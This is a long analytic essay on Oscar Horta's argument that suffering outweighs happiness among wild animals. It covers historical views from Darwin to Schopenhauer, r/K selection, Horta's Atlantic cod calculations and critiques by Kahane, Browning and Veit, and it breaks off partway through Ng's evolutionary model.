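# Oscar Horta's problem of evil in nature and the claim that suffering prevails among wild animals

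## The question from Darwin to 2009

The philosopher Oscar Horta uses the phrase "the problem of evil in nature" for the question of whether the natural world contains more that is bad than good for the animals living in it. Suppose that a female fish lays a million eggs over her lifetime and that the population of her species stays level. On average, two of the million survive to replace their parents. The other 999,998 die without breeding, most of them as eggs, larvae or very small fish, because of predators, hunger or cold water. Some may be able to feel by the time they die, and for those, dying makes up a good part of all they ever experience. Some species lay far more eggs than this. *The Problem of Evil in Nature* (Horta, 2015) gives a figure of up to 300 million at a time for the sunfish.

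Horta is professor of moral philosophy at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain. He holds that disvalue, his word for whatever makes a state of affairs worse, far outweighs the good in nature. He chiefly means the suffering and premature death of sentient animals, those that can have experiences that feel good or bad. Little of the material he drew on was new when he set out the argument in papers of 2010, 2011 and 2015. Nineteenth-century writers had already described the mortality among wild animals and argued about their misery, and by 2009 two authors had connected the biology to welfare.

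### God and the balance of nature

The classic problem of evil concerns a God who is omnipotent, omniscient and wholly good. Such a God would know of every evil, be able to prevent it and want to, yet evil exists. Some philosophers conclude that God and evil cannot both exist (the logical version of the argument). Others conclude only that so much evil makes God's existence unlikely (the evidential version). Believers often reply that God could not give humans freedom without allowing evil, or that hardship improves character. Neither reply does much to explain the suffering of an animal such as a caterpillar, which is why animal suffering is considered an especially difficult case.

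Horta presents his question as one aspect of this old problem, but it doesn't involve God. He asks whether the natural world is good or bad on balance, which an atheist can ask as readily as a believer. Answering either question leaves the other open. Nature could contain more pain than a perfectly good creator would permit even if happiness prevails, and misery could prevail without there being any creator. Darwin, whom Horta quotes twice, kept the two questions apart.

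In a July 1856 letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker, Darwin imagined a "Devil's chaplain" writing a book about the works of nature, which Darwin called "clumsy, wasteful, blundering low & horridly cruel". Horta uses the line as an epigraph and says in a note that it opens the letter, but it comes after remarks on wasted pollen and on whether certain jellyfish might take in sperm through the mouth with seawater. Darwin is complaining about waste in reproduction at least as much as about cruelty, which brings the line closer to Horta's argument than a complaint about predation would have been.

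Darwin discussed God in a later letter, *To Asa Gray*, written to the American botanist in May 1860. He wrote that he could not see the evidence of design and beneficence that others saw on all sides, because there seemed to him "too much misery in the world". He could not persuade himself that a good and all-powerful God had purposely created the Ichneumonidae, a family of wasps whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. But he could not attribute everything to brute force either. He was inclined to think that everything resulted from designed laws, with the details, good or bad, left to chance, though he admitted that this view did not satisfy him.

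Neither letter contains a judgement on whether happiness or suffering prevails, but Darwin made one in his autobiography, and it is the opposite of Horta's. In *My Religious Belief*, a chapter that his granddaughter Nora Barlow printed without the family's cuts in 1958, he judged that "happiness decidedly prevails", though he thought this would be very difficult to prove. He reasoned that natural selection has shaped animals to compete and multiply, and that either pain or pleasure can lead an animal to useful behaviour. Pain works well as a guard against sudden danger, but prolonged pain depresses the animal and lessens its power to act, while pleasure does not. Selection should therefore have made pleasure the habitual guide, and most sentient beings should enjoy more happiness than misery. Darwin added that a species whose members all suffered habitually and to an extreme degree would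 neglect to breed. Although he thought happiness prevailed, in the same chapter he called the existence of suffering a strong argument against an intelligent first cause, since the endless sufferings of "the lower animals" bring them no moral improvement.

Darwin's case for happiness is serious, and later writers have to answer it, but it has a gap. Habitual pleasures add up only in an animal that lives long enough to have habits, and the point about neglecting to breed applies only to animals that reach breeding age. Neither applies to a larva that starves on its third day. The same gap appears in the consolation that closes his chapter on the struggle for existence in the *Origin of Species*. He wrote that animals feel no fear, that they mostly die quickly, and that "the vigorous, the healthy, and the happy" live on and breed. Perhaps the survivors are happy, but he claims only that the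 rest mostly die quickly and without fear. The collation at Darwin Online, a digital edition of his works, records no change to the sentence across the six editions from 1859 to 1872.

In *On Nature*, published in 1874 after his death, the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued against taking nature as a model for conduct. Nature, he wrote, kills every living being, often after long torture, and cuts short "all but a small percentage of lives", by which he meant human lives. He divided animals, almost without exception, into "devourers and devoured". He concluded that if an omnipotent God made such a world, that God must will misery. Mill preferred to keep God's goodness and give up his omnipotence. On that view, humans have a duty to amend nature, including the nonhuman part of it. Mill did not weigh the total good in sentient beings' lives against the total bad. He denied that their good can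 have been the main purpose of nature, but this is compatible with their getting a fair amount of good out of it.

Arthur Schopenhauer weighed pleasure against pain more directly in *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer*, an English selection from a work of 1851. He wrote that anyone who believes the pleasure in the world outweighs the pain, or at least balances it, should compare the feelings of two animals, one of which is eating the other. Horta calls this "not a very rigorous" criterion, since animals have other sources of pleasure and pain than meals and predators, though he finds some truth in it. One could add that the test ignores how many times a predator eats, while its prey dies only once, and how long the prey lived beforehand, which may be years or an afternoon. Schopenhauer also held that pain is something positive while satisfaction is only the ending of some want or pain, a theory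 that partly settles the result in advance.

Schopenhauer thought animals were happier than humans, because they neither dread the future nor add up their past sorrows. He assumed that most of them live "just long enough to transmit their species" before something eats them. This is a large mistake, because in most species the great majority of animals die before they reproduce.

The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston drew the opposite lesson from much the same scene. In *Disvalues in Nature*, Rolston (1992) quoted the accusations of Darwin and Mill and asked whether they are true of nature in itself. He replied that the pleasures of the predator match the pains of the prey, and that pleasure and pain may not be the right measure, since predation has produced speed, keen eyesight and large brains in hunter and hunted alike. He also argued that well-adapted parasites do little harm,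 because a parasite that wipes out its host species goes extinct with it. This does not help with Darwin's wasps, whose larvae kill the caterpillar they live in. And the claim that the pleasures match the pains is no better supported by measurement than Schopenhauer's claim that they do not. Rolston's doubt about the measure itself is harder to answer, because someone who counts a falcon's eyesight as valuable in its own right can accept every death in the fish example and still think well of the natural world.

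### Fecundity and early death

But if the lives of individual animals are what matters, a good deal depends on how long those lives usually are. Let F be the number of offspring an average female produces in her lifetime, and s the share of them that survive to breed. If half the offspring are daughters, each female leaves F × s / 2 breeding daughters. In a population that is stable over the long run, this number must equal one, so s = 2/F. Each pair therefore leaves two surviving offspring on average, or one per parent.

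For the fish with a million eggs, s is one in 500,000. In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin estimated that the elephant, which he believed to be the slowest breeder of all known animals, has at least six young in a lifetime. With six young, s is one in three, so even among elephants two calves in three never breed. The formula holds only as an average over many generations, because populations rise and fall from year to year.

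The formula gives the number of animals that fail to breed, but not the age at which they die, which has to be observed. Darwin thought that laying many eggs or setting many seeds matters mainly because it compensates for heavy losses at one stage of life or another, and that this stage usually comes early. He marked 357 weed seedlings as they came up on a small plot of cleared ground, and 295 of them died, killed chiefly by slugs and insects. He also noted exceptions, estimating that the winter of 1854–55 killed four-fifths of the birds on his own grounds, which had already left the nest.

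Darwin also saw that prolific species need not be the most common. The fulmar lays a single egg, yet he reports a belief that it was the most numerous bird in the world. This matters when weighing happiness against suffering in nature, because the young of prolific species make up the overwhelming majority of all animals that ever hatch, even though a great many of the adults alive today may be slow breeders.

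Ecologists describe the growth of a population with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of individuals, and dN/dt is the rate at which that number changes. The intrinsic growth rate, r, is the rate per individual at which the population would grow if nothing limited it. The carrying capacity, K, is the population size the environment can support. Horta defines r and K more loosely. While N is small, the bracket is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. With r at 0.5 a year and K at 1,000, a population of 100 grows at a rate of 45 a year, a population of 500 at 125, and a population of 900 at 45. The equation is a simplification because the carrying capacity of a real habitat changes from year to year, as noted in an open biology textbook from VIVA, a consortium of academic libraries in Virginia.

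The logistic equation tracks only the net change in numbers, births minus deaths. When N equals K, births continue but deaths cancel them out. A herd of elephants and a shoal of cod can both be at K, with dN/dt at zero, while the herd loses a few calves and the shoal loses millions of larvae. The early deaths follow from the number of offspring and the population staying level, and the equation gives only a reason why it stays level.

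The two letters also gave their names to a theory of how reproductive habits evolve, which the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson proposed in 1967. In r-selection, storms, droughts or other disturbances repeatedly reduce a population far below K. The population then has room to grow, and selection favours traits that raise r, such as early maturity and many small offspring with little care. In K-selection, a population stays crowded near K, and selection favours animals that compete well, which tend to mature late and have a few large offspring that they look after. Eric Pianka listed the traits of each in 1970. The two kinds of selection were meant as the ends of a range, with most species somewhere between, so a mouse is r-selected compared with an elephant but K-selected compared with a cod.

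*r- and K-Selection Revisited* (Reznick, Bryant and Bashey, 2002) describes the theory as one of the first predictive models of life-history evolution, the study of how species come to differ in when they mature, how often they breed and how long they live. According to the paper, the theory dominated the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s, but opinion had turned completely against it by the early 1980s. Biologists objected that a single scale cannot capture all the variation. Sea turtles, for example, live long but also lay many eggs, so they fit both ends of the scale. They also objected that Pianka's list of K-selected traits did not really follow from life in a stable environment and looked more like the reverse of the r-selected list, and that the theory paid little attention to the ages at which animals die, which can shape reproduction more than crowding does. According to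 Hutchings's (2021) textbook on life histories, there were enough data by 1992 to test such ideas, and Stephen Stearns and Derek Roff each wrote a general book on the subject. A current Open Oregon textbook covers r- and K-selection under "Early Theories about Life History". Some biologists now speak of fast and slow life histories instead.

These criticisms do not affect the arithmetic. The critics rejected a theory of why some species have millions of offspring and others a handful, but they did not deny that the difference exists, and s = 2/F holds for a sea turtle whatever made it prolific. An argument about suffering that relies only on the numbers of young and of survivors therefore does not need the theory. An argument that uses the theory to say which animals are prolific, or why prolific animals should be so common, is weaker.

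### Ng and Tomasik

Writers on natural misery had seldom used these numbers, and ecologists had little reason to ask what the larvae experienced. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng brought the two subjects together in 1995 in "Towards Welfare Biology", published in *Biology and Philosophy*. He used the term "welfare biology" for the study of how well or badly animals' lives go, especially in the wild, and proposed an evolutionary model in which suffering exceeds enjoyment.

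The American writer Brian Tomasik reached a wider public with "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering," an essay he posted on his own website in July 2009 under the name Alan Dawrst. He revised it for a journal in 2015, under his own name. Tomasik points out that wild animals vastly outnumber those on farms, in laboratories and in homes, yet campaigners for animals attend mostly to harms that humans cause. He describes natural harms, including disease, parasites, hunger, cold and the chronic fear of predators. Since so few of the offspring of small, short-lived species grow up, he sees reason to doubt the common assumption that happiness outweighs suffering in nature.

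Tomasik acknowledges that an animal that dies just after hatching may not be able to suffer at all. Nobody knows at what stage sentience begins in most species, and if it begins late, the total amount of suffering could be much smaller. Because the estimate is so uncertain, he does not recommend large-scale interference with ecosystems. He asks for research, and he asks advocates to consider future technologies that might carry wild ecosystems to other planets. He recalls that he had been corresponding with Horta since 2008.

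## Horta's argument, 2010 to 2015

Horta drew on the biology that Ng and Tomasik had used and published the argument three times. The first version, *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (Horta, 2010), appeared in *Télos*, an Ibero-American journal of utilitarian studies. A Spanish article followed in 2011, in a special issue of the philosophy journal *Ágora*. The university's record lists it as *La cuestión del mal natural* (2011), "the question of natural evil", but Horta calls it "El problema del mal natural" in *Introducción* (2011), his preface to the same issue. Both titles refer to the same article, because Dorado Alfaro (2012), in *Una aproximación bibliográfica al problema del mal en la naturaleza*, lists the second title with the same page numbers as the university's record.

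"The Problem of Evil in Nature", a modified English version of the Spanish article, came out in June 2015 in *Relations. Beyond Anthropocentrism* 3.1, the first part of a special issue called *Wild Animal Suffering and Intervention in Nature*. In the Spanish abstract, Horta had described the prevalence of disvalue as a consequence that is hard to avoid, given evolution and scarce resources. He made the claim a little firmer in the English abstract, where he called it "unavoidable".

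### The steps

Horta's target is what he calls the idyllic view, the belief that happiness prevails over suffering in the wild. Horta does not number his premises, but in the 2015 paper they run roughly as follows:

1. The resources that animals need are scarce.
2. Natural selection favours whatever passes on genetic information, whether or not it makes animals happy.
3. Most animals are therefore r-strategists, which in Horta's usage means that they have very many offspring and give them little or no care.
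4. Nearly all of these offspring die early.
5. Most of those that are sentient when they die have suffered more than they have enjoyed.
6. So disvalue prevails in nature.

Premises 1 to 4 are biological claims, and observers can check much of their content by counting eggs and survivors. Premise 5 is an estimate of what animals experience. The step from these premises to the conclusion is ethical, because it assumes that an animal's suffering makes the world worse and that the bad in some lives can be weighed against the good in others. Horta defends the first assumption with a separate argument against speciesism, the practice of giving some beings' interests less weight because of their species.

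The argument needs both premises 1 and 2. Horta notes that scarcity alone need not cause mass death, because animals that did not act to maximise their genetic legacy could keep suffering fairly low even where food was short. But such animals would not have lasted. He also holds that evolution steers behaviour through pleasure and pain, so an animal suffers when it cannot eat or is being eaten. He infers that the supply and distribution of resources determine the balance between good and bad. This inference needs more support, because his account explains why a starving animal suffers but not how much it suffers compared with the pleasure of a fed one.

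To support premise 3, Horta argues in 2015 that caring for a few young requires complex behaviour, and that the animals capable of it tend to be specialists that are very sensitive to important changes in their habitat. Few lineages meet those conditions. In the 2010 paper, he writes that invertebrates are by far the most numerous animals and that they generally have many young, as do fish and amphibians. Citing Ng, he gives the examples of the American lobster, which can lay around 8,500 eggs, and the bullfrog, which lays between 6,000 and 20,000 on average.

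### Horta's reading of r and K

Horta introduces the two reproductive strategies through the logistic equation, but he is wrong about one of its terms, the carrying capacity K. In 2010 he treats K as the factor that determines what share of the young survive, and says a lower K means more casualties. In a note to the 2015 paper, he correctly calls K the carrying capacity but adds that it is ultimately "the odds each new individual survives".

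On the standard meaning of K, the claim about casualties is backwards, because a higher K increases the number of deaths without changing the odds of surviving to breed. Suppose that one pond can support 1,000 bullfrogs and another 10,000, that half the frogs in each pond are female, and that each female lays 6,000 eggs in her life. If both populations stay level, one egg in 3,000 produces a breeding adult in either pond. In each generation, 2,999,000 young die in the small pond and 29,990,000 die in the large one.

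His use of r has a similar fault. He takes it to be the number of offspring, but r is the rate at which a population grows when nothing limits it, and a species can have many offspring without its population growing fast. Froese and Luna (2004), in *No Relationship between Fecundity and Annual Reproductive Rate in Bony Fish*, compared fecundity with population growth in 49 species. They measured growth as the number of new spawners that existing spawners produce when the population is sparse. They found no significant relationship, although fecundity ranged from 368 to 10 million eggs. Horta cites this paper only for the number of eggs a sunfish lays.

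These mistakes do not defeat the argument. Horta says in the same 2015 note that he does not endorse r/K selection theory as a whole, which biologists had criticised for reasons that do not affect his argument. He assumes only that some animals reproduce by having as many offspring as possible and others by improving the chances of each one. He needs even less than that, because the formula s = 2/F implies that most offspring die whenever fecundity is high and the population is stable, whatever the values of r and K. Without the theory, Horta would lose part of his explanation of why nature is like this, but it would still follow that most of the young die. He has to establish separately what dying is like for them.

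### What the young experience

Many people think of life in the wild as pleasant, which is odd if nearly all animals die young. Horta's explanation is that they picture adult tigers, whales and elephants, which have few or no predators, or at worst an adult gazelle. He grants that the good in a gazelle's life may well outweigh even a terrible death, but he argues that gazelles are not typical, because most animals are not large vertebrates and most die before adulthood.

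A sceptic could reply that nobody can know what a tadpole feels or say whether its life is good or bad. Horta answers that this doubt would count equally against the idyllic view and his own. He also thinks the doubt is exaggerated, because people who know how an animal lives and dies can make an informed guess about its welfare and revise it as they learn more.

Horta guesses that a young animal that starves, or that a predator catches, dies painfully and has had almost no time for anything else. In 2015 he considers several reasons why this might overstate the suffering. Many of the young die before they are sentient. Sentience probably develops by degrees, so others may feel only faintly. Some deaths are very quick, and some animals that never reach adulthood still live long enough to enjoy themselves.

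Horta concedes that these points limit the disvalue "significantly". But he replies that many animals have better developed nervous systems when they die, and die very painfully. He argues that mild suffering still counts, and that across enough animals it adds up to an enormous amount. He also says that some animals have no early pleasures, and many have too few to make up for what follows. In 2010 he had answered similar doubts with a calculation for Atlantic cod, meant to show that even brief and improbable suffering adds up to a large total.

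These replies show that there is a great deal of suffering among the young, but premise 5 requires more than that. Many animals could die painfully even if most die painlessly. The point about mild suffering also applies to mild pleasure. If the faint pain of a million larvae adds up, so does any faint pleasure they get from feeding, and a larva that feeds for two weeks before something swallows it in an instant might feel more pleasure than pain. Horta has a reasonable case that the animals that starve have bad lives. For the rest, much depends on how and at what age they die, and he gives no figures for either. Even if most of the animals had bad lives, suffering would not necessarily outweigh pleasure overall.

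### Adding up good and bad

Not everyone thinks the total is what matters. Suppose ten animals live long, happy lives worth +100 units of wellbeing each, while ninety live short, bad lives worth −10 each. The happiness comes to 1,000 units and the suffering to 900. A defender of the idyllic view could accept this pattern, in which most lives are bad but happiness still prevails.

| Theory of value | How it treats the example | Verdict |
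|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Adds up all wellbeing and suffering: 1,000 − 900 = +100 | Good |
| Prioritarianism | Gives more weight to the worse off. If units below zero count double: 1,000 − 1,800 = −800 | Bad at this weighting |
| Egalitarianism | Counts the inequality between the two groups as bad in itself | Bad if the inequality counts for more than 100 units |
| Sufficientarianism | Requires a minimum level for everyone, here zero; ninety animals fall below it | Not good |
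| Views on which good never compensates for bad | Sets the 1,000 units aside and counts the 900 | Bad |

Horta uses these differences to argue that a person can judge nature to be bad without accepting that suffering exceeds happiness. He overstates the point for egalitarianism and prioritarianism when he writes that, on these views, the happiness of some animals cannot compensate for the suffering of others. Most people who hold such views allow some compensation and disagree only about how much happiness it takes. If the ten happy animals had lives worth +1,000 each, the prioritarian sum in the table would be 10,000 − 1,800, and the verdict would change. It would not change for someone who insists on a minimum level for everyone, or for someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for suffering.

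This range of views makes the conclusion easier to reach but also makes the prevalence of disvalue less important. Horta accepted in 2010 that people who reject speciesism would have reason to reduce the harm to wild animals even if happiness prevailed. The claim that disvalue prevails matters most to utilitarians, who might otherwise defend wild nature as a source of net happiness and think this justifies the bad lives of some animals. Horta himself sympathizes with those who would help the worst off even if this left animals that are doing well somewhat worse off.

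### What death takes away

Horta counts premature death as a disvalue in addition to suffering, because it deprives an animal of the good experiences it would otherwise have had. He calls this the standard reply to Epicurus, who argued that death cannot harm us because it has not happened while we are alive and we no longer exist once it has. Horta reasons that any being capable of positive experiences can be deprived of them, even without a concept of itself or its future, so death harms all sentient animals. He concludes that the huge number of early deaths makes the balance in nature even worse.

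Whether a particular death deprives an animal of anything depends on what would have happened to it otherwise. If a perch misses a newly hatched fish, something else will probably eat the hatchling by the end of the week. If the hatchling has one chance in 1,000 of growing up, an adult life is worth 1,000 units, and the alternative of a few more days and a painful death is worth −2 units, then its expected future is worth 1 − 1.998, or about −1. On these figures, being eaten now is slightly better for the fish than surviving the perch. If an adult life is worth 5,000 units instead, the expected future is worth about +3, and death now is a harm, though a tiny one compared with the loss of an adult life, which the fish would almost certainly never have had.

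Premise 5 makes this worse for Horta. The more certain it is that young animals' lives contain more suffering than positive wellbeing, the less they lose by dying a little sooner. He can count both a hatchling's suffering and a large loss of future happiness only if he compares its death with something much better than its likely future.

He could make that comparison by locating the harm in the whole set of conditions that kill nearly every hatchling, without which this one would have had years of life. It is natural to think this way about a child who dies of one disease in a place where several others would soon have killed her. The reasoning works for any single hatchling, since any of them might have survived, but it is harder to apply to a whole brood. If resources are scarce, as premise 1 states, a million hatchlings could never all have lived as adults, so counting all those adult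 lives as losses compares nature with a world that could not exist. The deprivation account avoids this problem for a healthy adult, which might have had several good years ahead of it.

Horta raises a different objection himself in 2010, acknowledging that utilitarians may call this double-counting. Suppose a larva dies after one unit of pain and would otherwise have had a life worth 50. The two outcomes, −1 and +50, already differ by 51 units, mostly because of the lost happiness. Subtracting another 50 from the first outcome, as a separate harm of death, widens the gap to 101. Horta replies that nothing essential in his argument depends on this extra harm, because the suffering still counts even if death adds no disvalue of its own. That seems right, and given the trouble with hatchlings, his argument is safer without it.

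### A problem of evil without God

Horta's problem of evil does not involve God. In the preface to the *Ágora* issue, he describes how the subject has moved from theology into applied ethics. Philosophers had argued for about forty years that animals' interests count morally, and anyone who accepts this has to ask how bad things are for animals in the wild and what reasons for action follow. Horta notes that some writers call this the "new" problem of evil. The prevalence of disvalue conflicts with the idyllic view of nature, but an atheist can give up that view and remain an atheist.

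The philosopher Yujin Nagasawa thinks that many atheists would have to give up more. His 2018 chapter, *The Problem of Evil for Atheists*, starts from what he calls systemic evil. Philosophers usually discuss particular evils, such as an earthquake or a genocide, but natural selection is a whole system that guarantees pain for countless animals. Atheists such as Richard Dawkins say they are grateful to be alive, which Nagasawa reads as existential optimism, the view that the world is good overall and that we should be grateful to exist in it. He argues that this optimism conflicts with systemic evil if our existence depends on that system.

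An atheist could respond by wishing that humans had come into existence some other way. Nagasawa replies that this amounts to wishing for different laws of nature, and that anyone who wishes for that does not really think this world is good. Theists face the same difficulty but have more ways to deal with it, because they can appeal to God or an afterlife to outweigh the misery of the material world. Most atheists believe the material world is all there is. He concludes that this problem of evil gives people a reason to abandon atheism.

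Kahane (2021), in *Optimism without theism?*, rejects that conclusion. He says that atheists who discover that the world is worse than they had thought should give up their optimism. Adopting theism instead would be wishful thinking, like that of a student who fails an exam and decides that the teacher is conspiring against him. Kahane also does not see what the system adds to the suffering it causes. Cancer is bad because of the pain and death it brings, and the world would be just as bad if something else had caused them.

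Kahane's remaining objection is that a vast amount of suffering does not by itself make the world bad overall, because there may be enough good to outweigh it. To show that the world is bad overall, Nagasawa would need something like the prevalence of disvalue, and Kahane cites Ng, Horta and Tomasik as writers who argue that most wild animals have lives with more bad than good in them. Even if they are right, the world could still be good overall, because human history may contain goods such as knowledge, friendship and art, which many people value far above mere pleasure. Someone who counts only pleasure and pain would probably find that the animals' suffering outweighs these goods. The future and any life on other planets would also have to be counted. Kahane concludes that if there is no God, we are in no position even to guess whether the world as a whole is good.

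Nagasawa has since narrowed his claim. In his *Response to Graham Oppy's Review of The Problem of Evil for Atheists*, which defends his 2024 book of the same title as the chapter, the optimist expects only that our environment is "not bad", overall and fundamentally, across the past, present and foreseeable future of life on Earth. This removes other planets and the distant future from the dispute and leaves the balance of good and bad on Earth, which is close to what Horta claims to have settled. Sugeng, in *Selfish Comparative Optimism*, reverses the comparison with theism, arguing that non-theists are better placed because they have no commitment to the goodness of the world.

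People might be grateful to exist even if the world is bad overall. Kahane thinks that they can be glad to exist in such a world, provided that their gladness is conditional. They can regret that sentient life arose, if it has brought more misery than happiness, and still be pleased that, given that it did, their own lives are going well.

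## Calculations and evolutionary models that test the claim, 2010 to 2026

Most animals die young, but whether suffering outweighs happiness depends on how many of the young can feel, how long they take to die and how good life is for the survivors. Horta assigned numbers to the first two factors for one population of fish, and later revised them so much that the balance between suffering and happiness reversed. Others have tried to work out this balance from evolutionary theory.

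### The Atlantic cod

Horta chose the Atlantic cod of the Gulf of Maine, a stock of about 33,700 tonnes in 2007. He assumed that each fish weighed 33.7 kg, which he admitted was too much, because this gives a round million adults. He then supposed that each lays two million eggs at a time, that one egg in ten becomes a young fish, that such a fish has a one-in-ten chance of being sentient, and that it suffers for ten seconds before it dies:

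1,000,000 × 2,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 s = 200 billion seconds

Horta's assumptions imply about 6,338 years of suffering per spawning, or about 380,000 years over six decades of annual spawning. He called these assumptions extremely conservative, although he mistakenly counted males as laying eggs.

Horta gave no figure for happiness to compare with the 6,338 years of suffering. A million adults live a million years in total between one annual spawning and the next. If that time is pleasant on the whole, happiness would balance suffering at an average intensity of about 0.6% of that of dying, and would exceed it at any higher intensity. The 2010 calculation therefore does not show that suffering exceeds happiness.

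Horta later decided that the estimates had been too moderate. Horta (2020), in *Confutando la Visione Idilliaca della Natura*, an Italian translation of a text that had appeared in Spanish in 2017, counted only 500,000 mothers. But he now supposed that half the eggs hatch, that nine in ten of the young become sentient, and that they suffer for ten minutes:

500,000 × 2,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 600 s = 270 trillion seconds

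The new total is about 8.5 million years per spawning, 1,350 times the earlier one. Leaving out the males halves the number of eggs, but the hatching rate is five times as high, the chance of sentience nine times as high and the time spent dying sixty times as long.

Horta counted only the 500,000 females when he calculated that there are 17.1 years of suffering for every year of adult life, and he concluded that suffering overwhelmingly exceeds enjoyment. Including the males, who also live through the year, lowers the figure to about 8.6. Horta added that suffering would still exceed enjoyment if an egg were 17 times less likely to produce a sentient animal. With the males included, there would then be about half a year of dying for every adult year, so suffering would be greater only if adult life is, on average, less than half as good as dying is bad. This may well be true of cod, but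 Horta does not argue for it.

Both versions fit one formula. Let e be the number of eggs laid per adult per year, averaged over both sexes, p the chance that an egg produces a young animal that can feel, and t the time it spends dying, in years. Let h be the average intensity of an adult's wellbeing, after subtracting its suffering, and d the intensity of the suffering in dying. The two sides balance when

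h / d = e × p × t

Happiness prevails if h/d is higher than this break-even value. The value doesn't depend on the size of the stock, so any error in stock size caused by Horta's overestimate of the cod's weight doesn't affect it. It is 0.006 with the 2010 inputs and 8.6 with the 2020 inputs. With the 2020 inputs, an adult's life would have to be, on average, more than 8.6 times as good as dying is bad.

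### How fish larvae die

The result depends mostly on p and t, so it would help to know them. Horta bases his 90% chance of sentience on the young having centralised nervous systems, which makes feeling possible but hardly establishes a probability. *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses of larval zebrafish* found that larvae only five days past fertilisation changed their behaviour after a potentially painful stimulus, and that stress and fear weakened the response. However, an animal can detect and react to damage without feeling pain, and the experimenters wanted further evidence, such as whether the larvae learn to avoid the stimulus.

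Animal Ethics' *The development of sentience in juvenile animals* notes that very few researchers have tried directly to find the age at which sentience begins. European law protects fish larvae in laboratories once they feed independently. Norecopa's *Legislation on fish research*, a Norwegian guide, says people commonly take this to mean day five for zebrafish, but a legal threshold is not evidence of what a larva feels. *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* denies that even adult fish feel pain, and objects to inferring pain from behaviour without considering the nervous system. If that is right, the cod in the calculation feel no pain. Animal Ethics' *New article on sentience in aquatic animals* (2026) says there are conclusive reasons to think many aquatic animals can suffer and enjoy themselves.

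Researchers know more about how larvae die, though the best figures are for other species. *Trade-offs between risks of predation and starvation in larvae* models Atlantic bluefin tuna and attributes 49% of early losses to starvation, 29% to eggs that fail to hatch and 20% to predators. In the model, the larvae begin to starve within 48 hours of needing to feed, and mortality peaks four days after hatching. Starving can take much longer than ten minutes. In *Born small, die young*, unfed sardine larvae stopped growing soon after using up their yolk, then shrank, and were all dead by day 11. In *Growth, survivorship, and predator avoidance capability of larval shortnose sturgeon*, unfed sturgeon survived for up to 22 days after absorbing their yolk.

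So Horta's ten minutes may be far too short for many of the young, while his 90% may be far too high. The two errors would pull in opposite directions:

| Inputs | Eggs per adult per year | Share that hatch and can feel | Time spent dying | Break-even h/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,000,000 | 0.01 | 10 seconds | 0.006 |
| 2020, males included | 1,000,000 | 0.45 | 10 minutes | 8.6 |
| 2020, but a 1% chance of sentience | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 10 minutes | 0.095 |
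| 2020, but a day spent dying | 1,000,000 | 0.45 | 1 day | about 1,200 |

The last row is exaggerated if a day of hunger is much less intense than a violent death, because d would then be lower. The two uncertain inputs are also connected. If cod die at similar ages to tuna, a great many die in the first days after hatching, when it is least clear that they feel anything.

### Many bad lives and the total

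Browning and Veit (2023) object in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* that Horta confuses the number of lives with the amount of suffering when he infers from many bad lives that there is more suffering overall. A survivor may live thousands of times longer than an animal that dies as a larva, and so have far more time to enjoy itself.

The objection is logically correct, but Browning and Veit apply it less successfully to Horta's cod. They take one clutch of two million eggs, which at the 2010 rates produces 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, of suffering. They compare this with the lives of two survivors that each live for 16 years, or 11,680 days in total. They score the suffering at 100 out of 100 and adult life at a barely positive 0.1, and report that total pleasure is more than eight times total suffering. Their inputs give a ratio of about five (1,168 to 231).

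A bigger problem is that a cod with 16 years to live can spawn repeatedly, while on average only two of all the eggs she lays in her lifetime become adults. After five spawnings of this size, suffering almost equals pleasure, and after a sixth it exceeds it. Pleasure would easily exceed suffering again if adult life scored 1 instead of 0.1. But Browning and Veit used only the 2010 figures. With the 2020 figures, a single clutch contains 6,250 days of dying, and the two survivors would need to average about 54 out of 100 to make up for it.

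Browning and Veit also doubt that dying is as bad as people imagine. Many predators kill quickly, with a bite to the skull or neck. Some, such as hyenas, eat their prey alive, but an animal in shock may feel little. The explorer David Livingstone described a "dreamy" state while a lion had hold of him. Rats become less sensitive to pain when they meet a cat, and a drug that blocks opioids reverses the effect. Browning and Veit suggest that pain is useful mainly for avoiding danger and for recovering afterwards, so an animal still trying to escape does better without it.

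The zebrafish experiment, in which fear weakened the larvae's responses, gives this idea some support in young fish. It is less relevant to starvation. Browning and Veit reply that slow deaths are usually less intense, and that even a death lasting weeks is short compared with most animals' lifetimes. They admit that this may not hold for very short lives, and it doesn't hold for a sardine larva that spends about half of its 11 days without food. They answer that such a short life adds little to the total anyway, but even small amounts matter when a stock produces hundreds of billions of these lives in a season.

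Horta's calculations leave out the pleasure a young animal may get from exploring, eating and resting before it dies. Suppose that a larva can feel for two weeks and then takes ten minutes to die. Pleasure throughout those two weeks, at about one two-thousandth of the intensity of the pain of dying, would balance that pain. The calculations also leave out any hunger or cold during the two weeks, which would offset some of that pleasure. Browning and Veit add that very young animals may feel less intensely. Larvae would then matter less compared with adults, but if pleasure and pain were weakened equally, this would not make a larva's own life better than neutral.

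Browning and Veit argue that critics of wild nature list the hunger, fear and disease of surviving animals but overlook the matching pleasures of eating, safety and recovery. They do not think that prey animals necessarily live in constant fear, because an animal can avoid dangerous places out of caution. They also suggest that simply being alive feels mildly good, since an animal that enjoys existing has a reason to keep itself alive. Over sixteen years, this mild pleasure would add up. But an animal that only wanted to avoid pain would also keep itself alive. In *Towards Welfare Biology*, Ng (1995) argues that animals should feel neutral most of the time, rather than mildly good, because feelings use up resources.

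### Ng's model and its error

In his evolutionary model, Ng assumed that pleasure and pain evolved as reward and punishment, so an animal tries harder when the difference between how success and failure feel is bigger. Both feelings use energy and tissue, and each further unit of feeling requires more than the last. Natural selection should then produce the biggest difference that the available resources allow.

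Let E be the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds in reproducing, S the suffering of one that fails, and n the number of failures for each success. Let C_E and C_S be what the two feelings cost. Selection maximises

E(C_E) + S(C_S), with C_E + n × C_S held constant

The cost of suffering counts n times because n animals suffer for every one that enjoys success. At the optimum, a little more spending must widen the difference equally on either side, which gives

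S′ = n × E′

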